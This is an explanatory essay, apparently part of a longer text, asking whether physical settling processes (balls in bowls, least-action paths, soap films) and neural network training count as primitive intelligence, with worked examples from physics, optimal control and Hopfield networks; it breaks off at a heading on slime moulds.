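# Can optimization without awareness be called primitive intelligence? Physical systems and machine learning

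## What is being claimed, and what do the words mean?

Many physical systems tend to settle into states where some quantity is as small as circumstances allow. A soap film on a wire frame contracts until no small change of shape would reduce its area, and a ball released inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. In machine learning, a computer adjusts the numbers inside an artificial neural network (a program built from many simple connected units) until the network makes few errors on a set of examples. These are all optimization in a broad sense. People also use their intelligence to get from poor situations to better ones, and some writers have inferred that intelligence begins in things much simpler than animals with brains, perhaps even in ordinary matter.

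A ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl, and a network in training reaches a low error, without either being aware of it. In its simplest form, the claim is that this makes both intelligent to a small degree.

The last sentence follows from the others only with a further premise, that reliably reaching a low value of something already amounts to a little intelligence. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University who studies how groups of cells build and repair bodies, comes close to supplying that premise. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* he argues that whatever true goals are, "there must exist primitive, minimal versions from which they evolved". His most basic case is a simple self-regulating circuit, such as a thermostat, and he adds that a minimal goal-directedness is present throughout physics. A companion text, *Mind Everywhere*, says that the highest forms of intelligence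 involve consciousness and thinking about one's own thinking, while the lower forms need only persistence and some flexibility in promoting a goal. Its position is more guarded than its title suggests, since it also denies that cells are intelligent in the way human beings are.

### Three readings of "primitive"

"Primitive intelligence" can mean a low degree of intelligence, an earlier thing from which intelligence developed, or a component from which intelligence is built. A single-celled organism swimming towards food is perhaps all three, which makes the meanings easy to confuse, but many other cases fit only one.

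A precursor of something need not be a lesser form of it. On the usual account, feathers kept dinosaurs warm or served for display before any dinosaur flew. They were a precursor of flight, but a feathered dinosaur that never left the ground did not fly to any degree. A component need not be a lesser form either. In *The Principles of Psychology*, finished in 1890, the American psychologist William James (1918) compared theorists who assemble a mind out of simple ideas to someone who explains houses by stones and bricks. A brick is part of a house but is not itself a small house. Components also need not be historical precursors. The standard method for training neural networks uses a nineteenth-century technique, which can hardly be an ancestor of human thought. Finally, something can be a lesser form without being a precursor. A pocket calculator does a small amount of the arithmetic that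 people do, but people are not descended from calculators.

Each reading therefore needs its own evidence. To show that the ball has a low amount of intelligence, we need a measure on which both the ball and the person can be scored, and a reason to think the measure tracks intelligence (a later section discusses candidates). To show that something is a precursor, we need a lineage from it to intelligence. To show that it is a component, we have to find it operating in an intelligent system and show that the system depends on it.

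Levin argues that any complex mental capacity can be traced back through evolution to precursors that invite the question whether they are really cognitive or just physics, a question he considers misguided. This establishes that there were precursors, but to show that they had a small amount of the same capacity, he also needs to show that no stage introduced anything new in kind. Gradual change supports him up to a point, since it makes any sharp line look arbitrary. But people also learn Portuguese gradually, and it doesn't follow that newborns speak it slightly. The evolutionary argument also doesn't apply directly to balls and thermostats, because they are not evolutionary ancestors of anything with a mind.

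The evolutionary history is less settled than the argument from ancestry suggests. In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin quote the bee researcher Lars Chittka, who doubts that there is a clear boundary between simple learning and cognition, and that the simple kind evolved first, because the same neural circuits can support both. The lack of a clear boundary would support the continuity view, but doubt about which came first weakens the picture of a ladder from simple learning up to cognition. They also report the philosopher Fred Adams's complaint that writers in this field equivocate on words like "learning" and "decision-making", loosening them until they apply to cells and plants. Switching between meanings of "primitive" is a similar mistake.

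Jacob Browning, a philosopher of AI who has written about "mindless learning", defends something like the component reading. He points to evolution, markets and machine learning as cases where many trials, some variation and some indication of success produce improvement with no learner in charge. He concludes that much of what people call mind can be broken down into capacities that are themselves mindless. If he is right, optimization may well be one component of mind, but this does not support the idea that each component has a little mind in it, and if anything counts against it.

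### One ball in one bowl

A ball in a clay bowl illustrates most of the vocabulary. Let x be the ball's position along a line across the bowl, and let h(x) be the height of the surface there. Height is the objective function, the quantity that the process minimizes or, in other cases, maximizes. The bowl imposes a constraint, a condition that limits which states are possible, because the ball cannot pass through the clay. Without the bowl, the ball would drop to the floor, so "lowest" always means lowest among the permitted states.

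Now suppose the potter left a ridge across the bottom, so that in some convenient units

h(x) = x⁴ − 2x² + 0.3x.

This surface has two dips, one near x = −1.04 at a height of about −1.31 and the other near x = 0.96 at about −0.71. The ridge between them peaks near x = 0.08. The left dip is the global minimum because no permitted position is lower. The right dip is only a local minimum because it is lower than the positions close to it but higher than the left dip.

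Fill the bowl with syrup, so that the ball creeps downhill and never builds up speed. From any starting point to the left of the ridge it ends in the left dip, and from any point to the right it ends in the right one. Each dip is an attractor, a state the system tends towards, and the starting states that lead to it form its basin. The syrup matters because it carries energy away as heat. Physicists call this settling relaxation, and without friction of any kind it would not happen; the ball would roll back and forth forever. (With only a little friction the ball can coast over the ridge, so one has to count its speed as part of the starting state.)

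A ball in the right-hand dip stays there because the surface affects its motion only through the slope directly beneath it, and that slope carries no information about the deeper dip on the other side. The University of Queensland's teaching page *Finding Local Minima using Gradient Descent* illustrates the same limitation with a drop of mercury that rolls down a plastic sheet and stops somewhere low, though possibly not at the lowest point.

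Some minimizing descriptions don't depend on friction. In *Nature's Cost Function*, Greydanus, Strang and Caruso treat action, a physical quantity, as an objective function for whole paths. The next section covers their approach.

### Training a network and using it

A neural network contains a large collection of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training needs examples, a formula that scores the network's errors on them (the loss, which is the objective function here), and a program that changes the weights. The usual method is gradient descent, repeated small changes in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For a single weight w and loss L, each step replaces w by

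w − η · dL/dw,

where η sets the size of the step. If L = w² and η = 0.1, a weight that starts at 1 goes to 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.512, and so on towards zero. A large network does the same with billions of weights together, usually estimating the slope from a few examples at a time.

Browning describes how OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3. The trainers hid words in a vast number of texts, and the network guessed each missing word, at first at random. A measure of how far each guess was from the original word was then used to correct the network's weights. (For models of this type, the hidden word is always the next one.) When people use the network after training, the weights no longer change. The units compute their values from the input text, and the network outputs a prediction, with no right answer to compare it against.

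"The network finds a low error" is true only of training, and even then the network does this together with the program that adjusts it. The University of Queensland page applies its picture of the rolling drop to two processes. One is learning, which changes the weights. The other is the settling of activations, the momentary values of the units, in networks whose signals cycle round. So some networks also move downhill while in use, but on a different surface, and by changing their activations rather than their weights.

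An essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences credits current AI systems with language, reasoning and imagination, and says these capabilities emerged from fitting large networks to large amounts of data. One can accept that and still deny that the fitting itself is intelligent, because processes often lack the properties of what they produce.

The rest of this discussion uses four working definitions. Optimization is a system's tendency to reach, from many starting points, a small set of states that rank high on some measure. A choice is an outcome that depends on the system's own evaluation of alternatives open to it. Planning means using a model of consequences to compare sequences of steps before taking them. Coherence means that the parts of a text or behaviour fit together, whatever produces the fit, so even a photocopier can produce coherent prose. By these definitions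 the ball in syrup optimizes, but nothing said about it so far gives any reason to think that it chooses or plans.

### Two kinds of awareness

The claim is also that neither system is aware, and "aware" can mean two things. The philosopher Ned Block distinguished them in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995). Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as with pain or the taste of coffee. A state is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block gives speech the least weight of the three because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

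Block's main example is blindsight. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet when asked to guess, they can often say correctly how a line there is oriented. These patients seem to lack experience of the line, but they also lack access to the information, so they cannot use it in the normal way. Block therefore rejects the inference from blindsight that experience has the function of making information usable, because that inference attributes the function of access to experience.

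The ball has no access consciousness because it has no reasoning or speech that could use information. A network in training has at least the beginnings of such machinery, but the error signal normally changes its weights without becoming information it could report. A finished language model is harder to classify. It can use what a user types to produce text, and in intermediate reasoning if it does any, so it arguably meets part of the definition of access, while the question of experience stays open. The phrase "without awareness" is therefore safe to use for the ball but needs explaining for the network. Chis-Ciure and Levin make no claim about consciousness when they attribute intelligence to cells. Whether intelligence requires either kind of awareness is disputed, and is discussed later.

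### Iron filings, Romeo and the torpedo

James wanted a test that an outside observer could use to tell whether something has a mind. Iron filings sprinkled near a magnet fly to it, but if a card covers the poles, the filings press against the card indefinitely and never travel round its edge. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way round. Romeo's end is fixed and his path can vary without limit, whereas the filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only by luck. James also compares air bubbles with a frog under an upturned jar of water. The bubbles lodge beneath the glass, while the frog swims back down, explores, and comes out under the rim.

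In the bowl analogy, the card and the jar create local minima. To escape, the frog has to move away from the air for a while, which the bubbles never do. Escape alone is not a sufficient test, because a good shake can also throw a ball over a ridge. James's stricter criterion is "the pursuance of future ends and the choice of means for their attainment". The John Templeton Foundation's *intelligence without a brain* gives a looser version, crediting him with defining intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal by different means. This version omits choice, and a system can vary its means without choosing among them.

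The test gave awkward results even in the nineteenth century. If an experimenter puts acid on a headless frog's right knee, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If that foot is amputated, the frog will often use its left. Some physiologists took this as evidence of purpose in the spinal cord. James reports their reasoning but declines to say whether they were right. He also remarks that such a frog moves almost as regularly as a jumping-jack.

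Half a century later, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* that purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, a condition that machines could meet. In negative feedback, signals from the goal correct the system according to how far it still is from the goal. The essay grew out of wartime work by Wiener and Bigelow on a device to predict where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*).

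They classified behaviour in steps. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if all the energy comes from the immediate input, as with a thrown object. Only active behaviour can be purposeful. A clock is active and orderly but not purposeful, because it works towards no final condition. A gun isn't purposeful either, because it works just as well when fired at random. A torpedo that steers by signals from its target is purposeful. They then separated systems that only follow a source, like an amoeba, from those that predict, like a cat that runs to where the mouse will be.

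This scheme treats the two halves of the plain claim differently. The ball in the bowl gets its energy from whoever lifted it to the rim, so it is passive, and the question of purpose does not arise. A training run looks much more like the torpedo, because the computer has its own power supply and the measured error determines each correction. Training can also fail in the way that Rosenblueth and colleagues describe for badly damped feedback, where a machine following a light overshoots by more each time and misses. With L = w² and the step size raised to 1.1, the weight goes from 1 to −1.2 to 1.44, and never settles. But the feedback belongs to the whole training set-up, and a finished network making a single prediction receives no signal from any goal.

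The three men were defining purpose, not intelligence, and they conceded that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal" was vague. The philosopher Richard Taylor disputed their account in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. Their condition is also weaker than James's. A simple torpedo homing on a ship behind a harbour wall steers into the wall, and in that case it behaves more like James's filings than his Romeo, because it doesn't find a way around the obstacle.

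## Does a thrown ball or a ray of light choose its path?

Unlike a homing torpedo, which steers by signals from its target, a ray of light or a thrown ball gets no signals from its destination. Yet physicists can work out its path by comparing whole routes, including the parts still to come, and picking the one with a special property. If the ray or the ball made this comparison itself, it would be doing something very like planning, and the case for primitive intelligence in physics would be strong.

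### The quickest route for light

In the seventeenth century the French mathematician Pierre de Fermat proposed that light travelling between two points takes the quickest route. In air alone this is a straight line. Light is slower in water, so the quickest route from a lamp in the air to a point under water bends at the surface. Glick, in *The Principle of Least Action and Teleological Explanation in Physics*, explains the bend with a comparison from the American physicist Richard Feynman. A lifeguard who wants to reach a swimmer quickly should run some extra distance along the beach before getting into the water, because running is faster than swimming.

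Suppose the lamp is at height h₁ above the water, the other point is at depth h₂, and the horizontal distance between them is d. If the light crosses the surface at a horizontal distance x from the lamp, then

travel time = √(h₁² + x²)/v₁ + √(h₂² + (d − x)²)/v₂,

where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of light in air and water. The time is least where a small change in x makes no difference to it, and this happens when

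sin α / sin β = v₁ / v₂.

This is Snell's law of refraction, where α and β are the angles that the ray makes with the vertical in air and in water. Light travels about three quarters as fast in water as in air, so a ray that enters the water at 45° continues at about 32°.

René Descartes had already published the law of refraction in 1637, with a derivation that compared light to tennis balls hit through thin cloth. Fermat thought the derivation was bad and set out to refute the result. He was astonished to derive essentially the same law from the assumption that light takes the quickest path (McDonough, 2009, *Leibniz on Natural Teleology and the Laws of Optics*). Descartes's followers were not persuaded, partly because they believed that light travels faster in denser materials, which would mean its route is not the quickest. Only in the mid-nineteenth century did experiments show that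 light travels more slowly in denser materials, as Fermat had assumed.

Feynman asked of light, "Does it smell the nearby paths, and check them against each other?" In 1678, the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens had described a mechanism that involves no checking. In his theory, every point that a light wave reaches becomes the source of a new small wave, and these waves combine to form the next wavefront. A wavefront that meets water at a slant slows down on one side first, so it turns, and the angle agrees with Snell's law. Nothing in this process depends on where the light will end up. In Fermat's principle, the person doing the calculation picks the destination. A lamp shines in all directions, and the principle is used to find which of its rays passes through that point.

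### A ball caught after two seconds

Feynman begins *A special lecture* with a memory of his high-school physics teacher, Mr Bader, who saw that he was bored and told him about the principle of least action. It does for a moving object roughly what Fermat's principle does for light. The action of a path is

S = ∫ (T − V) dt,

where T is the object's kinetic energy (½mv², for mass m and speed v) and V is its potential energy (mgx, for an object at height x near the ground, where g is the acceleration due to gravity). To get the action, we take the difference between the two energies at each moment and add it up over the whole journey. The principle, in its simplest form, is that an object going from one place to another in a given time follows the path with the least action.

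Someone throws a 1 kg ball straight up and catches it at the same height 2 seconds later. Take g as 10 metres per second squared. To compare possible flights, let the height at time t be

x = a · 5t(2 − t),

where a is a number we can vary. Every such path starts and ends in the hand, and the ball rises to 5a metres. The total of the kinetic energy over time comes to 33.3a², and the total of the potential energy to 66.7a, so S = 33.3a² − 66.7a.

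| a | Greatest height (m) | Kinetic total | Potential total | Action (joule-seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 8.3 | 33.3 | −25 |
| 1 | 5 | 33.3 | 66.7 | −33.3 |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 75 | 100 | −25 |
| 2 | 10 | 133.3 | 133.3 | 0 |

A real ball follows the path with a = 1 and rises 5 metres. Going higher adds potential energy, which lowers the action, but the ball must also move faster to return in time, and the added kinetic energy raises the action. Beyond 5 metres, the increase is larger than the decrease. The action changes little near the best path. A path 10 per cent higher (a = 1.1) has an action of −33.0, only 1 per cent from the minimum.

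*Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action* (Terekhovich, 2015) contrasts the action principle with Newton's method by the information each requires. Newton's method calculates the next position from the initial position and velocity, or from two positions very close together. The action principle calculates the path between a given start and finish.

The two methods give the same path, and we can see why by cutting the flight into short steps of duration Δ. Call the heights at the ends of the steps x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. The height x₂ affects the kinetic energy only in the steps just before and just after it. If we vary x₂ and leave the other heights alone, the action stops changing when

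x₃ = 2x₂ − x₁ − gΔ².

The same condition holds for every other height in the flight, and it is Newton's law written in time steps. Without gravity, the ball would rise the same distance in each step as in the one before. Gravity reduces that distance by gΔ² each time. With half-second steps, gΔ² is 2.5 metres, so we can calculate the next three heights from the first two, 0 and 3.75 metres: 5, 3.75 and 0 metres. We don't need to know in advance that a hand will be there to catch the ball.

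So a statement about the whole path can be broken into statements about its smallest parts. Jakob Bernoulli noticed something similar when he worked on a 1696 problem that asked for the curve down which a body descends most quickly between two points. He saw that any portion of such a curve must itself be the quickest between its own ends.

A computer can also search for the path directly. The method mentioned in the last section, which treats action as an objective function for whole paths, starts with a guessed path and uses gradient descent to shift all the positions along it until the action stops falling. For six physical systems, the results nearly match the known motions. The computer really does search among alternative paths with both ends fixed, but the ball flies only once.

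### Knocking the ball off course

Suppose something hits the ball from below at the top of its flight and gives it an upward speed of 2 metres per second. One second later, when it should have been in the hand, it is 2 metres above the hand. It comes down about a fifth of a second late. The rest of the flight obeys the action principle as well as the first part did, but with a new endpoint. Unlike William James's Romeo, who would have found another way to Juliet, the ball does not correct for the blow to reach its original endpoint.

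By the working definition given earlier, the thrown ball does not even optimize, because different throws lead to different landings and no friction brings them together, as it does in the bowl of syrup. The set of paths that satisfy the action principle contains every motion that Newton's law permits, so the fact that all the flights end up in this set shows only that they obey the law.

### Least, or only stationary

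"Least action" is a misleading name because the action only has to be stationary, meaning that a very small change in the path does not change it to first order. Height is stationary in the same sense at the bottom of a valley, at the top of a hill and in the middle of a mountain pass.

Light reflected from a curved mirror does not always take the shortest route. Suppose a lamp and an eye are at opposite ends of a diameter inside a circular mirror of radius 1 metre. Light that bounces off the mirror halfway between them travels 2.83 metres. If it bounced a third of the way along the mirror from the eye to the lamp, it would travel only 2.73 metres. The reflected light takes the halfway route, the longest with one bounce, because only there does it leave the mirror at the same angle at which it arrived. In the 1750s Jean d'Alembert and Patrick d'Arcy used concave mirrors as an objection to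 the idea that nature is economical, as Veldman (2023) relates in *Mathematizing Metaphysics*.

An oscillator fails to minimize action in a different way. A 1 kg mass on a spring that swings to and fro once every 2 seconds can stay at rest in the middle, with an action of zero. On another path, the mass moves 10 centimetres to one side and back in a smooth arc (half a sine wave). If this takes half a second, the action is about +0.037 joule-seconds, higher than for resting. If it takes one and a half seconds, the action is about −0.021, lower than for resting. The changeover comes at 1 second, half a period. Over the same one and a half seconds, a path with an arc to each side has an action of about +0.029. The mass can therefore stay at rest even when resting is a saddle point, with a higher action than some nearby paths and a lower action than others.

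(The action of a mass like this can never be a maximum, because adding a fast enough jiggle to any path always raises it.)

If the ray or the mass were trying to save time or action, these would be mistakes. But both behave as they do everywhere else, which suggests that trying to save time or action doesn't explain their paths.

### Adding up all the paths

Quantum mechanics gives alternative paths a larger role. In Feynman's formulation, the probability that a particle goes from A to B depends on every path between them. Each path contributes a number that we can picture as an arrow. The arrows all have the same length, and each points at an angle S/ħ, where S is the action of the path and ħ is a constant of nature, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. To find the probability, a physicist joins the arrows end to end and squares the distance from the first tail to the last tip.

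For the 1 kg ball, a trial path that is 5 millimetres too high at the top has an action that differs from the true path's by about 0.00003 joule-seconds. Divided by ħ, this difference turns the arrow through about 5 × 10²⁸ full circles. A path very slightly higher than this one has an arrow pointing in a quite different direction, so the contributions of such neighbours cancel. Around the path with a = 1, the action is stationary, so the arrows of its closest neighbours point almost the same way and add up. These neighbours lie within about 10⁻¹⁷ metres of it at the top, much less than the width of an atomic nucleus, so the ball seems to have a single path.

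On this account, the alternative paths affect the result, but nothing evaluates them. Every path contributes an arrow of the same length, whatever its action, and no step in the sum ranks or rejects paths. The cancelling also works equally well around a minimum of the action and around a saddle point, which is shaped like a mountain pass. Terekhovich quotes a less careful description from Feynman, in which the particle "smells all the paths in the neighborhood" and picks the one with least action. This is wrong as a description of the arithmetic, because no step in the sum corresponds to smelling or picking.

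Physicists mostly treat the possible paths as a device for calculation, but Terekhovich argues that a system moves along all of them at once in a realm of possibility, and that only one becomes actual. Even if he is right, this wouldn't make the outcome a choice, because his proposal makes the alternatives more real but adds nothing that evaluates them.

### The dispute about purpose

Philosophers and physicists have argued since the seventeenth century about whether such principles make physics teleological, meaning that it explains events by the ends they serve. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz defended a teleological principle for light, in which a ray follows the "most determined" path. This is the path whose distance multiplied by the resistance of the medium is unique among neighbouring paths. It can be the longest path, so concave mirrors are not counterexamples to his principle.

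McDonough thinks that modern philosophers have dismissed Leibniz too quickly. Leibniz's explanation of the light's path refers to an outcome (the light reaches C by the easiest path, so it must pass through B), and if someone tilted the mirror, the path would change so that it was still the easiest. Ordinary purposive explanations, such as that a bear is swatting at a beehive to get honey, share both features. Leibniz knew the objection that a ray has no cognition and does not look for the best route. He answered that a law of nature determines the path without the ray deciding or foreseeing anything, and that any foresight would be God's. He also held that every physical event has a complete mechanical explanation as well as a purposive one.

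McDonough considers several objections. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that water poured into a pool moves so as to produce a flat surface, and nobody sees a purpose in that. Ernest Nagel worried that if a ball returning to the bottom of a bowl had a goal, nearly every process would have one, and the term would no longer distinguish anything. McDonough replies that Leibniz never wanted to separate purposive systems from the rest and could accept that purposes are everywhere. This is a fair defence of Leibniz, but it doesn't much help someone looking for the beginnings of intelligence, because if every physical process has a purpose, having one is no reason to call only some of them slightly intelligent.

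McDonough also argues that light meets most of Nagel's own conditions for a goal-directed process, including persistence in the face of disturbances, since a change in the medium changes the path in a compensating way. But this compensation depends on describing the path with both ends fixed. If you aim a laser at a spot on the wall and slide a thick block of glass into the beam at a slant, the beam shifts sideways and misses the spot, whereas a bear that meets a barrier goes around it and still gets the honey. A different ray, leaving the laser's position in a slightly different direction, would now reach the spot, and Fermat's principle correctly describes that ray.

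Pierre Maupertuis made a bolder claim than Leibniz in the 1740s. He defined the action of a moving particle as its mass times its speed, added up over the distance it travels (a precursor of the formula above), and called this quantity "the true expense of Nature". The mathematician Leonhard Euler supported him. Veldman reports that McDonough, in a later work (2020), used this episode to argue that teleology still had a real place in Enlightenment physics. Veldman is interested in how it lost that place. He thinks the mathematics refuted it, because Maupertuis needed three claims that could not all be true: that action is a kind of budget, that nature always uses as little of it as possible, and that the principle covers all physical processes.

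The first difficulty was with the idea that nature uses as little action as possible. This idea requires a zero point and a difference between using action and gaining it, but Euler found that the sign of the action makes no difference and that one can add a constant to it. A line of algebra also turns Maupertuis's quantity into the total over time of mass times speed squared. Leibniz had taught that mass times speed squared is conserved, so critics asked whether nature was minimizing its use or only conserving it.

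The concave mirror counted against the claim that nature uses as little as possible, though Veldman doubts that it was decisive by itself. A defender could reply that nature takes the minimum wherever the geometry allows one, but could not then also claim that the principle was universal. Universality had other problems. A balanced lever does not move, so it has no path and its action is zero. In a collision, the quantities to be found are the final velocities. Maupertuis handled these cases with two new principles that minimized different quantities. Euler tried to prove that the law for bodies at rest was equivalent to the original principle, and at one step he relied on nature's intention to be sparing. The result had the wrong sign, and he had to add that the difference between a maximum and a minimum does not matter in nature. After 1753 he stopped discussing purpose in connection with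 action. Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who gave the principle its general form, regarded it as a simple result of the laws of mechanics.

Veldman makes a good case against Maupertuis's idea that nature saves some quantity. His argument doesn't refute Leibniz's weaker version, which requires only that the path be special in some respect.

The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem argued in 2018 that quantum theory removes any remaining need for purpose, because Feynman's sum explains the action principle without it. Glick doubts this. The sum and the principle agree for large objects, but their agreement does not settle which explains the other. Even if the principle derives from the sum, it can still describe something real. Unlike Huygens's waves, the sum is also not clearly a causal explanation, because its paths run through an abstract space of possible configurations and it is hard to say what physically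 interferes with what.

Glick instead treats the action principle as a constraint on a system's whole history, comparable to the conservation of energy. We can explain why a pendulum never swings higher than its release point by saying that energy is conserved, without listing the forces at each moment or supposing that the pendulum wants to save energy. On this view, explanations by least action are genuine and non-causal, but differ from familiar explanations by purpose. This seems the most plausible of the three accounts. It explains why the principle is so useful, and it fits the fact that we put both ends of the path into the calculation, whereas a goal would have to be something the ball tends to reach.

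### The equation shared with optimal control

The best modern argument for a link between physics and intelligence starts from an equation. Let S(x, t) be the action of the actual path from a fixed start to position x at time t. For a particle of mass m,

∂S/∂t + (1/2m)(∂S/∂x)² + V(x) = 0.

This is the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, from nineteenth-century mechanics. A closely related equation is central to optimal control, the theory of how to steer a system while minimizing a quantity such as fuel or time, and to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.

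The relative is Richard Bellman's equation. Let J(s) be the lowest possible cost of getting from situation s to the end. Then

J(s) = the minimum, over the available moves, of [cost of the move + J(next situation)].

Suppose a driver can go home through either of two villages. The road to the first village takes 2 hours and the rest of the trip takes 5, while the road to the second takes 4 hours and the rest takes 1. The first road is quicker, but the totals are 7 and 5 hours, so J is 5 and the driver should take the second. The equation, like Bernoulli's remark about the curve of quickest descent, depends on the fact that the rest of a best route must itself be a best route.

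Now let the cost per second be T − V, and let the controller set the velocity u at each moment. For very short steps, the controller has to minimize ½mu² − V + u ∂J/∂x, and the best velocity is u = −(1/m) ∂J/∂x. Putting this back into Bellman's equation gives

∂J/∂t = (1/2m)(∂J/∂x)² + V(x),

which is the Hamilton–Jacobi equation with S = −J. (The sign changes because S is the action up to now and J is the cost still to come.) The match is exact, and on its strength one might conclude that a falling ball and a good driver are doing the same kind of thing.

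Physicists and mathematicians have long used matches like this. Johann Bernoulli, Jakob's brother, found the curve of quickest descent by treating the falling body as a ray of light in a medium where light speeds up as the body does. Because the two problems had the same form, the solution of one also solved the other. Shared mathematics shows that certain quantities depend on one another in the same way, so theorems and methods carry over, but it doesn't show that the same process produces the dependence in both cases. A driver who looks up the values of J and compares two roads satisfies Bellman's equation, and so does a tram that compares nothing but runs on rails somebody laid along the best route.

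The parallel also fails where minimizing would make a difference. No path of least action exists for the mass on the spring if it starts in the middle and must be back there after one and a half seconds. An excursion of 10 centimetres has a lower action than resting, one of 20 centimetres has a lower action still, and the action keeps falling without limit as the excursion grows. A controller therefore has no Bellman minimum to find, but the mass still moves according to Newton's law.

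Guo and Schölkopf (2025), in *Physics of Learning*, propose that learning itself follows a principle of stationary action. They derive Bellman's equation from such a principle, and say that this part is textbook material. They also adapt Fermat's principle, replacing travel time with the number of observations a simple statistical model needs to reach a given accuracy, and ask which data would minimize that number. With p input variables, the best data set has to grow in blocks of p observations rather than one at a time, and they conclude that efficient learning requires planning. In their example, whoever selects the data does the planning.

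Their new proposal concerns Adam, a widely used refinement of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. They choose a "potential energy" based on how probable the model makes the data, and a "kinetic energy" based on how steeply that probability changes with the weights. They then set this kinetic energy equal to that of a moving particle and derive an update rule that Adam approximates. Because they chose one of the two matched expressions with efficient estimation in mind, the result is weak evidence that learning and falling are the same kind of process. The proposal may still be a useful way to organize learning algorithms, though they say it needs experiments.

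Any rule for how a system changes, dx/dt = f(x), can easily be derived by minimizing some quantity. One such quantity is the total of (dx/dt − f(x))² over time, which is zero if the system follows the rule and positive if it doesn't. Gradient descent run backwards, which makes a network worse at every step, also minimizes a quantity of this kind, just as ordinary gradient descent does.

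## Can matter solve problems by settling into a state, and can it learn to do so better?

A soap film, unlike a thrown ball, loses energy as it moves, and it soon settles into one of a few shapes from many different starting points. Some of these shapes are solutions to problems that people find hard.

### Soap films and the shortest network

Suppose a company wants to link several towns with as little road as possible and can put junctions anywhere. The shortest network is called a Steiner tree. It is easy to find for three or four towns, but the number of possible layouts grows very quickly as towns are added. The problem is NP-hard, so a fast general method for solving it would also give fast methods for many other problems in scheduling, packing and logic. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

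A soap film seems to need no method. When two parallel glass plates with pegs fixed between them are dipped in soapy water and lifted out, films stretch from peg to peg across the gap. A film's energy is proportional to its area, and since the gap has the same width everywhere, the area is proportional to the length of the network seen from above. Where three films meet, they pull equally hard, so the pulls cancel only at angles of 120°, the same angle found at the added junctions of a Steiner tree.

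In 2004 Bringsjord and Taylor argued in *P=NP* that this settles the most famous open question in computer science, whether computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Inserting the pegs takes a number of steps proportional to how many there are, and dipping and withdrawing add two more. If the film then settles into the shortest network, and if a computer can simulate ordinary physics without much delay, a computer could also find that network quickly.

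But balanced forces guarantee only a local minimum. A film connecting four pegs at the corners of a rectangle 15 cm wide and 10 cm high can have two junctions joined by a horizontal piece, with a total length of 32.3 cm, or by a vertical piece, with a total length of 36.0 cm. In both cases all the angles are 120°, and any small shift of a junction makes the film longer. A film that forms the second way will therefore stay that way, although it is 11 per cent longer than it needs to be.

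The computer scientist Scott Aaronson could find no published experiment showing soap films missing the true minimum, so he did one at home with glass plates, copper rods and liquid soap, mostly using 3 to 7 pegs, and reported it in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005). With 3 or 4 pegs, the film usually formed the shortest tree connecting them. With more pegs it often didn't, and dipping the same pegs again could produce an entirely different tree. Some films enclosed a triangular bubble, which no Steiner tree contains, and some left a peg out. Others started in a poor shape and slowly improved, which could take about ten seconds even with 4 or 5 pegs.

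The trials were informal, and Aaronson admits that misplaced pegs and his own handling could explain some failures. But the results agree with the theory, which predicts that films get stuck as the ball in syrup does in the shallower dip.

Protein molecules fold by settling into low-energy shapes, and they mostly do so quickly and reliably. Aaronson thinks evolution probably selected proteins whose energy landscapes have no bad local minima, since a protein that folded unpredictably would harm the organism. There would be no reason to expect a protein engineered to encode a hard logical puzzle to fold so well. Reliable settling can therefore result from whatever shaped the landscape, so it is little evidence of the system's own ability.

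Getting stuck is also less of a problem in landscapes with a great many dimensions, Ganguli (2026) argues in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*. At a local minimum, every direction has to lead upwards. If there were 100 independent directions, each as likely to go up as down, the chance of this would be about one in 10³⁰. He concludes that most minima in such landscapes lie near the bottom, so a system stuck in one has still done fairly well. A film on seven pegs has at most five junctions to move, so it gets little help from this.

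### A memory made of valleys

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network of simple units, modelled on the interacting spins in a magnet, that stores each memory as a local minimum, or valley, in its energy landscape. Ganguli explains that the model showed how a network of neurons could recall a whole fact from part of it, and that it led to later kinds of neural network. Hopfield shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Geoffrey Hinton for this line of work.

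Each unit i has a state sᵢ that is either +1 (on) or −1 (off), and each pair of units has a connection of strength wᵢⱼ, the same in both directions. The energy is

E = − Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ,

where the sum includes each pair once. A positive connection lowers the energy when its two units agree, and a negative one lowers it when they differ. To store a pattern, set each wᵢⱼ to the product of the two units' states in that pattern.

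A network of three units can store the pattern on, off, on. The outer units match, so w₁₃ = +1. The middle unit differs from both, so w₁₂ = w₂₃ = −1. The stored pattern and its inverse (off, on, off) satisfy all three connections, so each has an energy of −3. The other six states each have an energy of +1.

The network now starts in a damaged version of the memory, with all three units on. The units update one at a time. Each adds up the states of the others, multiplied by the strengths of their connections to it, and takes the sign of the total as its new state. If the total is zero, the unit keeps its state. The left unit's total is (−1)(+1) + (+1)(+1) = 0, so it stays on, as does the right unit. The middle unit's total is (−1)(+1) + (−1)(+1) = −2, so it switches off. This lowers the energy from +1 to −3 and recovers the pattern. In general, a unit switches only when its state and its total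 have opposite signs, and each switch lowers the energy by twice the size of the total, so the network has to come to rest.

The network restores any single unit we damage. The stored pattern and its three damaged versions form one basin, and the mirror image and its neighbours form the other. This is a simple kind of robustness, in which the network reaches the same end state after a disturbance. But the person who set the connections already had the pattern, and so far the network has no way to acquire a memory by itself.

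### The slime mould on a ring

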